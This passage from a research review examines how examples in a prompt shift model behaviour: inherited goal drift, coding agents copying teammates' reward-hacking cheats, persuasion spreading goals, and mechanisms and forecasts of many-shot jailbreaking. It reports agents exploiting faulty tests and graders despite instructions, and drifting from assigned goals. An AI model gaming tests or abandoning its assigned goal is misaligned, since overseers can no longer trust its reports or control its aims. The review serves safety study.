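The developers have not published the sizes of these models, and the more capable models did not consistently hold to their goals better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so better than their smaller counterparts after the switch. But they drifted more in a different test, where the agents had an explicit profit goal and received emails and news articles urging them to abandon it. The two models scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is complete drift, while the smaller models scored 0.5 to 0.6.

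### Agents that inherit another agent's drift

Newer models mostly resist such pressure when they run a task from the start. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model newer than GPT-4o mini. They then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

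In a harder version where the goal changed after 32 rounds, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old money in the wrong shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. But this behaviour is poor evidence that the models had adopted a goal, since an agent that had come to care about emissions would not invest its new money for profit.

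Another test comes closer to showing a goal that persists. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The models that kept seeking profit may have retained the old goal or failed to register that the instructions had changed, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

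Inherited drift also depended on the task. When the agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, where the choices were simpler, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The models came from several developers, and Menon and colleagues did not vary size systematically.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Coding agents often work in teams and read each other's submissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether they copy each other's reward hacking, that is, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions told it not to work around the tests and to report any task it could not complete.

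Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two percentages come from live teams, so part of the gap could exist because some problems make cheating easier for everyone. Vaid ruled out this explanation in later experiments by planting the same cheat in the records of randomly chosen groups, and the effect remained. In one of these experiments, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it held one. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 44% to 96%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

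Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the cheat may supply a method that the agent would not have thought of. Both seem to play a part:

- A sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen no cheat. This points to permission.
- When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. This points to method.
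- Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which fits a mixture of the two.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than copying a teammate's text, so it must have picked up the idea of the cheat. The literal copying that induction heads perform can't explain this by itself.

To see whether the change lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on this problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the earlier cheat was still in their context. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rates were 39% and 32%. These results are consistent with the behaviour depending on the visible example, and they give little support to the idea that agents carry a new goal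 with them. Passing the tests was already part of the task, so the example mainly changed how agents tried to pass them.

### Ability and willingness

Vaid compared six commercial models and two small open ones but did not isolate the effect of size. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested 14 models with a wider range of sizes. They first trained some small open models until they learned to cheat on coding tests. They then showed 3, 5 or 10 of these models' submissions, all from other tasks, to agents that had not had this training. The table shows how often some of those agents cheated on a new task, as a percentage, when the submissions hid the cheat in a file that looked like ordinary testing code:

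| Model | 3 submissions | 5 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 12.7 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Copying a cheat requires both the ability to reproduce it and a tendency to use it. Most of the smaller open models almost never copied the cheat, possibly because they did not understand it. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, so its low rate is more likely to reflect its safety training. Copying could therefore increase with model size at first, as models become able to cheat, and then depend mostly on how developers train them. The comparison can't confirm this because the models also differ in age, design and training.

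The low rate for GPT-5.5 also depended on the situation. With ten submissions in view, it cheated in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it received an error report. An agent that cheats only after an honest attempt fails seems to use cheating as a fallback rather than prefer it for its own sake.

The two studies also rank developers differently. Claude models were among the most likely to copy bad examples in one study and the least likely in the other, although the versions differed. So a model's resistance to one kind of bad example is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

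Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will spread through a series of agents that each learn from the previous one's passing submissions. Suppose a small share x of those submissions are cheats. An agent that sees k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one cheat. If it copies with probability θ, it produces a new cheat with probability kθx. Honest attempts pass with probability u, so the share of cheats in the next round is about kθx/u. Each round therefore multiplies the share by:

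R = kθ / u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In an invented example with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks (u = 0.8), so cheating fades. On hard tasks (u = 0.25), R is 2, so the share of cheats doubles each round until they are too common for the approximation to hold. In the experiments, cheating grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, as their code gained more persuasive comments in defence of the cheat. Cheating can spread this way if each agent simply copies the last, without any of them adopting a lasting goal.

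### Goals that spread by persuasion

Agents can also pass on goals by arguing for them. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gave one agent an idea or goal in its system prompt and let that agent persuade others through ordinary messages. The goal could spread through the group, survive in shared files after the agents' contexts were cleared, and change what the whole system was working towards. It did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas. This is better evidence of a changed goal than copied code is, but it concerns persuasion rather than few-shot demonstrations.

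It is hard to know how much agents influence each other outside planned experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grader, and that the platform saved its fraudulent proofs to a shared library where other agents found them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another case, in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the examples there may have reached mainly agents that were misbehaving anyway.

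## Is the shift carried by a task vector?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a task vector carries the shift. On harmless tasks, a task vector can replace the examples, and vectors from longer prompts usually work better. A simplified model of that process also produces a power law, like the one Anthropic found for many-shot jailbreaking. But copying could produce the same law, and the closest test so far is evidence against one simple version of the idea.

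### What the hypothesis predicts

According to the task-vector hypothesis, a model condenses the harmful examples into an activation near the end of the prompt. Later layers then use that activation as a description of the task, perhaps "answer whatever the user asks". On this account, more shots make the activation a larger part of what the later layers receive, reduce the accidental detail it contains from particular examples, or do both.

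Three results together would confirm the hypothesis:

1. Extraction: prompts with different harmful examples share a component in their final activations, and equally long prompts with harmless examples lack it.
2. Transfer: when researchers insert that component into a prompt with a harmful request and no examples, the model complies about as often as it does after the examples. A vector from 200 shots works better than one from 8.
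3. Removal: when researchers delete the component but leave the examples in the prompt, the model refuses again and can still learn harmless tasks.

Transfer alone would be weak evidence, because many vectors weaken refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The vectors reliably changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. Removing the part of a vector that interfered with refusal only partly restored safety. A vector from harmful examples might therefore work only because it disrupts refusal. Researchers could check this by inserting an equally large vector from harmless examples.

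Studies of fine-tuning show what convincing evidence could look like. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training. They found a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the activations, that controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these results don't show that examples in a prompt act through the same features.

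### A toy model of the power law

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues derive a power law from a simplified model of in-context learning. It has three stages:

1. Early layers gather the information from each shot at the shot's last token.
2. One attention head in a middle layer averages over those tokens and writes the result at the final question.
3. Later layers use this average and the question to produce an answer.

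If vᵢ is the vector that the head would write after reading only shot i, its output after n shots is:

h_n = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n) / n

Let v be the mean vector over all possible shots, and let K be the covariance of the vectors, which measures how much they vary and in which directions. This K is unrelated to the floor in the earlier power law. The attack succeeds with probability f(x + h_n), where x represents the final question.

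With few shots, h_n can be far from v because it depends on which examples happen to be in the prompt. Averaging n independent shots divides the covariance by n. If d is the remaining error, h_n − v, a second-order expansion around x + v gives:

f(x + h_n) ≈ f(x + v) + (slope of f) · d + ½ dᵀHd

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes how the function curves. The errors average to zero, so the slope term disappears. The curvature term doesn't, because it depends on the squares of the errors. Its average is the trace of HK (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by 2n, so:

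expected success ≈ f(x + v) + Tr(HK) / (2n)

The first term is the success rate with a clean summary. The second is the effect of noise, and it is negative when noise makes success less likely. This term halves each time the number of shots doubles, so the success rate approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. The negative log-likelihood approaches its limit at the same rate if the limiting probability isn't zero.

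This fits the "cleaner" version of the hypothesis, but not the timing of the rise in Claude 2.0's harmful answers. Averaging reduces noise most over the first few shots, but Claude's rates began to climb only after 8 or 16 shots. The third column below shows a curve of the form a − b/n, chosen to match the measured rates for deceptive requests at 8 and 205 shots. The fourth column illustrates another way to get the same power law.

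| Shots | Measured success (%) | Averaging curve (%) | Shots' share of attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 38 | 24 |
| 32 | 18.4 | 57 | 39 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 66 | 56 |
| 128 | 51.2 | 71 | 72 |
| 205 | 72.7 | 73 | 80 |

The averaging curve predicts a success rate of 38% at 16 shots, more than six times the measured rate. The expansion assumes the noise is small, so it may not apply to so few shots. Averaging could still produce a late rise if the model complied only when its summary was accurate in many directions at once. Success would then stay near zero until the noise fell far enough. But that condition is an extra assumption that the derivation doesn't justify.

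The other route involves the start token, a marker at the beginning of the prompt. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so the start token competes with the shots. If it weighs as much as w shots, the shots' share is:

n / (n + w)

The fourth column uses w = 50 only as an illustration. Anil and colleagues considered a start token that attracts less attention than a single shot, but the formula is the same in both cases.

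On this route, extra shots make the summary stronger, even if they don't make it cleaner. This more easily explains a late, large rise in success. In the illustration, the shots' share goes from 24% to 72% between 16 and 128 shots. If the later layers produce compliance only once the share is high enough, success will stay low at first and then climb. Small differences between topics in the share required could also lead to large differences in the number of shots needed. Violent requests needed about three times as many shots as deceptive ones, but the corresponding shares in the illustration are 80% and 58%.

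The start token's share is w / (n + w), or 1 / (1 + n/w). This has the same form as the version of the power law that levels off at both ends, with an exponent of 1 and w in place of n₀, so the route also gives a reason for the flat start.

Neither route explains why exponents vary. Both approach an exponent of 1 as shots accumulate, whatever the task or model size, but the larger Claude models often had larger exponents than the smaller ones. Differences in the start token's weight, w, could look like some of this variation over a short range of shots. On logarithmic axes, the start token's share after n shots has a slope of magnitude n / (n + w), so a model with a smaller w would seem to have a higher exponent. But the curve would keep getting steeper, with the magnitude rising from 0.14 at 8 shots to 0.80 at 205 if w is 50, whereas a power law gives a straight line.

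Anil and colleagues left tests of both routes to future work. Even if one proved correct, that wouldn't show that a task vector carries the shift, because the toy model also covers simple copying. An induction head that continues a repeated sequence is a special case of the model, in which the head does the averaging.

### Heads that copy wrong answers

Better evidence for copying comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 examples with consistently wrong labels, such as "sport" for every vegetable, and tested them on 14 text classification datasets. GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong labels the examples had taught, rather than just becoming confused.

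To find where in the model false examples began to lower accuracy, Halawi and colleagues decoded a prediction from each layer as if it were the last. Accuracy with true and false examples was similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 of GPT-J on almost every dataset. With false examples, GPT-J's average accuracy was 37.4%. Disabling only the attention heads after layer 16 raised it to 47.6%, while disabling the other main components of those layers had almost no effect.

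The researchers traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. When the question is about a beet, such a head attends to the labels of other vegetables in the prompt and promotes the same wrong label. Ablating the five strongest of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of all its heads, closed on average 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples. It reduced accuracy little when the examples were correct, and ablating five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using a separate toy dataset, so they were not specific to one task.

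This is causal evidence that a bad example can influence the model without a task vector, because the heads read individual labels instead of one summary. But the ablation left most of the gap, and when only half of the labels were wrong, it closed only 15%. Researchers had not yet defined function-vector heads, so Halawi and colleagues couldn't check whether any of the five heads also encoded the task.

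A later paper, *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, identifies two more groups of heads that help process false examples. It also suggests that models handle such tasks by first working out the ordinary answer and then changing it as the examples require.

Label copying is also easier than a jailbreak, because the wrong label already appears in the prompt, while a harmful request needs a long answer that no example contains. False induction heads therefore can't explain many-shot jailbreaking by themselves. The gap between early and late layers also showed no clear trend with model size, so it doesn't explain why larger models would be more susceptible.

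### Signals inside jailbroken models

In Anil and colleagues' test with unfamiliar speaker labels, the activations for the new labels gradually aligned with the direction that separates user from assistant. When the assistant spoke first, the model initially reversed the labels' roles, then corrected them. With the normal labels, the alignment hardly changed.

The model had clearly inferred something abstract from the prompt, but it was who was speaking, not how the assistant behaves. The alignment formed over the first few exchanges, so it can't explain why success rates were still rising at 205 shots. The researchers also didn't alter the direction to see whether the model's answers changed.

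*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) tested such an intervention. The researchers added user and assistant vectors to the activations, hoping that the model would stop treating the invented replies as its own. Every version either was too weak to reduce the attack or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. This would be expected if the attack and in-context learning share a mechanism, but the researchers suggest that the model may instead have treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise.

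A second line of work looks for heads that favour or oppose refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. In two models with 7 billion weights, it found some heads that supported refusal and others that supported continuation. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded 16.0% of the time against Llama 2. Amplifying three refusal heads cut this to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

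That competition suggests that a task vector carrying this shift would have to represent how the assistant behaves, not just that the prompt contains bad advice. Liu and colleagues found that harmful answers had little effect on the assistant's wider behavior when the prompt presented them as documents. But Deng and colleagues didn't use many-shot prompts, so nobody knows whether harmful examples act on the same heads.

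Examples might also work by switching refusal off, without any summary of a harmful task. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared requests that two Llama models refused with successful attacks based on the same requests. The attacks suppressed some heads in early layers, while heads in the middle layers still registered the harm. Directly suppressing eight of the early heads made a model comply with more than 95% of requests it had refused. The researchers caution that real attacks may also work in other ways.

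The many-shot attack may be an exception to this pattern, since Yin and colleagues pooled it with several other attacks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to check whether a prompt still looked harmful inside the model. Most attacks looked safe in the early layers and harmful in later ones, but attacks based on examples still looked safe in the final layers, so the model may not recognise their harm at all.

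### The closest direct test

No published study appears to have extracted a task vector from a harmful many-shot prompt and tested it by transfer and removal. The closest experiment is in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, where Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether harmful examples put a model into the same internal state as steering does.

The researchers first steered the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 so that it stopped refusing. They then placed between 1 and 64 of its harmful answers before a new request as examples, and ran the model without steering. They measured the distance between the model's activations with steering and its activations with the examples. If examples and steering worked the same way, this distance should have shrunk as the researchers added examples.

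The steered activations were closest to those from the prompt with no examples, which the model refused. They were further from the activations at 32 and 64 shots, even though the attack succeeded more often there. Mishra and colleagues conclude that many-shot jailbreaking and steering reach a similar result by different means.

This counts against the idea that the examples only push the model along its refusal direction. It is weaker evidence against a task vector, because the distance includes every difference between two activations. Suppose steering moves an activation 3 units north, and the examples move it 3 units north and 10 units east. The examples produce the whole northward change, yet the distance to the steered activation grows from 3 to 10. Hundreds of lines of text will change a model's activations in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal. The steering vector also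 came from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not from a many-shot prompt.

Mishra and colleagues also proved that, under practical assumptions, almost no steered activation exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. A model accepts only a finite number of prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost always gives an activation that is not one of those points. The proof does not rule out a near match, which might be enough to produce the same behaviour.

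### How much can one vector hold?

Evidence from harmless tasks broadly supports the idea that adding examples to a prompt improves the task vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples and inserted them into prompts with no examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from longer prompts restored more accuracy. The improvement roughly matched what the model gained from having the additional examples in its prompt.

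Whether the vectors became cleaner as examples were added depended on the model. In Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts usually grew more alike, which supports the "cleaner" version of the hypothesis. They also tended to get smaller, so the summary didn't get stronger if strength means vector size. In some Qwen3 models, the vectors became more varied and larger, which counts against the "cleaner" version.

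In the two exceptions, the models had to count items of a certain kind in a short list. They got much better at these tasks with more examples, but even the vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. This may be because counting requires intermediate results that the models don't store in a single activation.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong and colleagues found a more general limit by testing tasks that run in both directions, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase. With ten examples in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model got every answer right. With only a task vector, it got 55% right, which is close to chance. It usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case.

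Their explanation treats the vector as a single blended example, which pairs an average question x̄ with an average answer ȳ. In their simplified model, this gives the mapping:

W = ȳ x̄ᵀ

Every output of W points along ȳ. If W turns x into y and y into x, both must therefore lie on that line, and applying W twice must return the original vector, so y = x or y = −x. Copying fits y = x, and antonyms may roughly fit y = −x. These were the two-way tasks on which a single vector did well, with accuracies of 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms.

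One vector may be able to carry a general rule to comply with every request, but a rule that depends on the request could be harder to carry. When every example showed discrimination, Claude 2.0 still refused to help with deception, so its behaviour depended on more than a general instruction to comply. Dong and colleagues inserted several vectors at different points in the prompt, but this helped only slightly on two-way tasks, raising accuracy from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5% when the prompt also contained four examples.

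A prompt may also contain more than one task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) used task vectors to study how models perform several tasks at once. A many-shot prompt that mixes fraud, insults and discrimination might produce several vectors, and their average might not represent any of them well. Even a single-task prompt can give an impure vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed vectors are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question.

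Long answers are also a problem for a transfer test. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that transferable task vectors form mainly at the token just before an answer, although the task can be identified almost everywhere. When an answer had several parts requiring different tasks, an inserted vector supported only the first part. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, so a single insertion might produce a compliant opening followed by a refusal, even if the model normally rebuilds its summary of the task from the examples as it writes.

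There is little evidence about vectors from much longer prompts. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) compared vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 examples of ordering relations, such as which numbers divide which. The vectors formed fairly distinct clusters up to about 30 examples, after which the clusters began to overlap. If vectors from harmful examples followed the same pattern, they would have settled long before Claude's success rates stopped rising. But the tasks are very different, and the clusters come from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances.

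### Learning without a single summary

Alternatively, the model may treat the examples as training data. Theorists have studied this possibility in simplified transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on linear regression. Dong and colleagues summarise that work as showing that each attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the procedure developers use to adjust a model's weights. The real weights stay fixed, but the output changes as though they had been adjusted.

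One step of gradient descent, starting from zero, gives a mapping proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples, where xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its answer. Applied to a new question x, this gives:

answer ∝ (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The product xᵢ · x is large when the two questions are similar, so the model weights each earlier answer by how closely its question resembles the new one. This requires no summary independent of the question, so a vector taken from one request might transfer poorly to another.

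This account fits the finding that harmful examples usually work better when they match the topic of the final request. It explains less well why varied examples from other topics also succeed, unless the model represents all harmful requests as similar. The evidence that real language models work this way is also weak. Mishra and colleagues note that later researchers struggled to reproduce the idealised results in practice.

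The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since Dong and colleagues derived task vectors within a model that performs gradient descent. In their tests on a larger Llama model, a vector blended from ten examples did better than one real example in four of five task groups. A single vector could therefore be much more effective than a single harmful example, which almost never worked on Claude 2.0.

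*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the process in terms of probability. A model starts with a belief about what kind of text it is continuing, and each shot provides evidence that changes it. Steering changes the starting belief instead. If that starting belief puts near-certain probability on a harmless assistant, it may take many shots to visibly change the model's behaviour, which would explain a late rise.

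The simplest version of this account, in which every shot carries equal weight, predicts too sharp a rise in harmful answers. Between 16 and 32 shots, Claude 2.0's odds of answering a deceptive request harmfully grew 3.6-fold. At that rate, another 32 shots would have raised the share of harmful answers to about 75%, but it reached only 37%. Later shots may add less evidence than earlier ones, or the requests may differ so much in difficulty that the average share rises slowly.

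The account doesn't settle whether a belief of this kind is stored in a task vector or spread over many components. In its experiments, the effects of shots and steering were additive. Mishra and colleagues dispute that this makes shots and steering equivalent, and two interventions can push behaviour in the same direction while acting on different parts of a model.

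## Can a shift be predicted before it happens?

Researchers can partly predict a shift before it happens. They can closely predict when a model with 7 to 9 billion weights will change its answers to yes/no personality questions if they already have measurements over the same range of shots. Forecasting the effect of long harmful prompts from short ones is much less reliable. A model's activations can also reveal a shift before the model answers, but in one test on larger models, the activations were only moderately related to later harmful answers.

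A forecast of a shift can take three forms. The first is to measure a behaviour's probability with a few shots and extend the curve to estimate its probability with many. The second is to estimate the flip point, the number of shots at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not. The third is to read the model's activations just before it answers, which requires access to its internals but no curve.

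### Extending a curve with Bayes' theorem

The power law describes the shape of many-shot curves, but its parameters don't say what a model infers from the examples. Arora and colleagues derived an alternative from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model is weighing two accounts of a conversation, that it features a harmful assistant or an ordinary one. The law then has three ingredients:

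- The prior, ρ, is the probability of each account before any examples.
- The likelihood, P, is the probability of a harmful response under each account.
- The learning efficiency, K, is how much each shot counts as evidence. At K = 1, each shot counts as one full update.

After n shots, the odds that the assistant is harmful are:

odds = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) · (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

The plus sign marks the harmful assistant and the minus sign the ordinary one. To predict the next response, the law averages the two likelihoods, weighting each by the updated probability of its account:

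P(harmful response) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

In the invented example below, the harmful assistant gives a harmful response 80% of the time and the ordinary assistant does so 0.8% of the time. The prior for the harmful assistant is 0.001 and K is 0.05, so every 10 shots multiply the odds by 10. The other columns change one factor at a time.

| Shots | Original (%) | Prior ten times lower (%) | Efficiency halved (%) |
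|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 8 | 3 |
| 40 | 73 | 40 | 8 |
| 60 | 80 | 79 | 40 |

Lowering the prior delays the rise in harmful responses by 10 shots, however long the prompt. Halving the efficiency doubles the number of shots needed to reach a given rate of harmful responses. At 20 shots, the model with the lower prior and the model with the halved efficiency give harmful responses equally often, but by 60 shots the model with the lower prior gives them twice as often as the other. A forecast from short prompts therefore depends on working out whether a low rate comes from a low prior or from low efficiency.

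### How well the laws extrapolate

Arora and colleagues tested the law on their toy networks, before any fine-tuning. They fitted it to the first part of each curve and measured its error on the rest, as a fraction of the average probability. They did the same for the simple power law and for the version that levels off at both ends. These are the average errors for networks with at least three layers, since smaller ones didn't learn from examples on this task:

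| Share of the curve used | Bayesian law | Power law | Power law that levels off at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law did best with very little data, but its lead disappeared once 10% of the curve was available. A version with many more adjustable parameters fitted whole curves about as well as any law, but when extrapolating from the first 5%, it had the largest error of all, 0.182. A close fit to existing data is therefore poor evidence that a law can forecast.

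Post-training made the curves harder to fit. When fitted to the whole curve, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.028 on the original networks, 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after training on preferred and rejected sequences. The other laws' errors rose by similar amounts. This matters because anyone forecasting a jailbreak is working with a post-trained model.

Arora and colleagues also fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. These fits used whole curves, so they don't test whether any law can extrapolate on a real model. The prompts were at most about 8,000 tokens long, compared with nearly 70,000 for the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

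The Bayesian law fit worst on harmful requests, where a forecast would be most useful. Its error was between 19% and 121% of the average probability on requests from HarmBench, compared with between 1% and 11% on questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The researchers scored only the probability that an answer would open with the words "Here is how", so even a perfect forecast would not show whether the model went on to give harmful instructions.

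### What instruction tuning changes

If instruction tuning changed only the prior, a developer could forecast the finished assistant's curve by measuring the pretrained model's curve and shifting it. Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability the model assigned to that behaviour being wanted still rose to almost 1. They concluded that tuning changes the probability a model gives each task but leaves what it has learned about the tasks intact.

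Their fitted values for learning efficiency don't fully support this:

| Behaviour | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

Efficiency more than doubled for harmful requests and fell by more than half for the three traits. The likelihoods also changed. For harmful requests, the probability of the demonstrated opening under the harmful account fell from 0.85 to 0.39. Efficiency and likelihood together determine how much evidence each shot provides, so higher efficiency doesn't by itself mean the tuned model needs fewer shots. But a developer has no reason from these fits to assume that only the prior changed, and a forecast based on that assumption could be far off.

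### Locating the flip point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, adds steering to the Bayesian picture. Their formula gives the log-odds of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't occur:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

- N is the number of shots.
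- m is the steering strength, positive if it pushes towards the behaviour and negative if it pushes away.
- a is how strongly the model responds to steering.
- b is the log-odds with no shots and no steering.
- γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates.

To match the power laws seen in earlier work, Bigelow and colleagues assume that each shot adds less evidence than the one before, with the nth shot adding an amount proportional to n^(−α). Summing over N shots makes the last term proportional to N^(1−α). It would be γ·N if every shot carried the same weight.

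The behaviour flips when the log-odds reach zero, which is a probability of 50%. Solving for N gives:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the flip comes at 6² = 36 shots. Steering towards the behaviour with m = 1 brings it forward to 5² = 25, and steering away with m = −1 delays it to 7² = 49. The table shows the probability of the behaviour in each case.

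| Shots | m = 1 (%) | No steering (%) | m = −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 27 | 12 | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 27 | 12 |
| 36 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| 49 | 88 | 73 | 50 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 95 |

The predicted flip point is very sensitive to α. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the flip without steering would come at 88 shots instead of 36. A developer would need a precise estimate of α to predict a flip point far beyond the prompts already tested.

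### How accurate were the predictions?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of yes/no questions. Three covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two covered nihilistic views, such as the belief that life has no meaning. They tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the model's answers over 100 random prompts.

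They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and observed flip points was 0.97, and it was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B. The formula also worked on a task with three possible answers, in which the examples swapped the labels for the mood of financial news.

These results don't show that the formula can forecast the effect of longer prompts. The researchers held out steering strengths, not shot counts, so the formula had already been fitted to results at every prompt length it had to predict. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted flip points are accurate, since the correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were twice the true value.

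The formula also described a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities. This model took on the traits after only a few examples, while the smaller ones often needed more. This fits the view that larger models learn faster from their prompts, but the comparison covers only a few models and uses questions that are easy to shift.

Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. On the others, the formula failed under very strong steering, which pushed the models' answers towards an even split between yes and no. Steering vectors also got weaker when Bigelow and colleagues computed them from prompts with several shots and scaled them to equal length. They have no explanation for this. On harmless tasks, task vectors usually improve with more examples, so the two kinds of vector may capture different things.

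### A test on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues' success rates for Claude 2.0 offer a rough check on forecasts of real harmful answers. Without steering, the flip-point formula has three adjustable numbers, so the rates at 8, 16 and 32 shots determine it exactly. The table compares the resulting forecasts for longer prompts with the measured rates:

| Shots | Deceptive, forecast (%) | Deceptive, measured (%) | Discriminatory, forecast (%) | Discriminatory, measured (%) |
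|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 | 36.7 | 48 | 33.2 |
| 128 | 57 | 51.2 | 98 | 64.5 |
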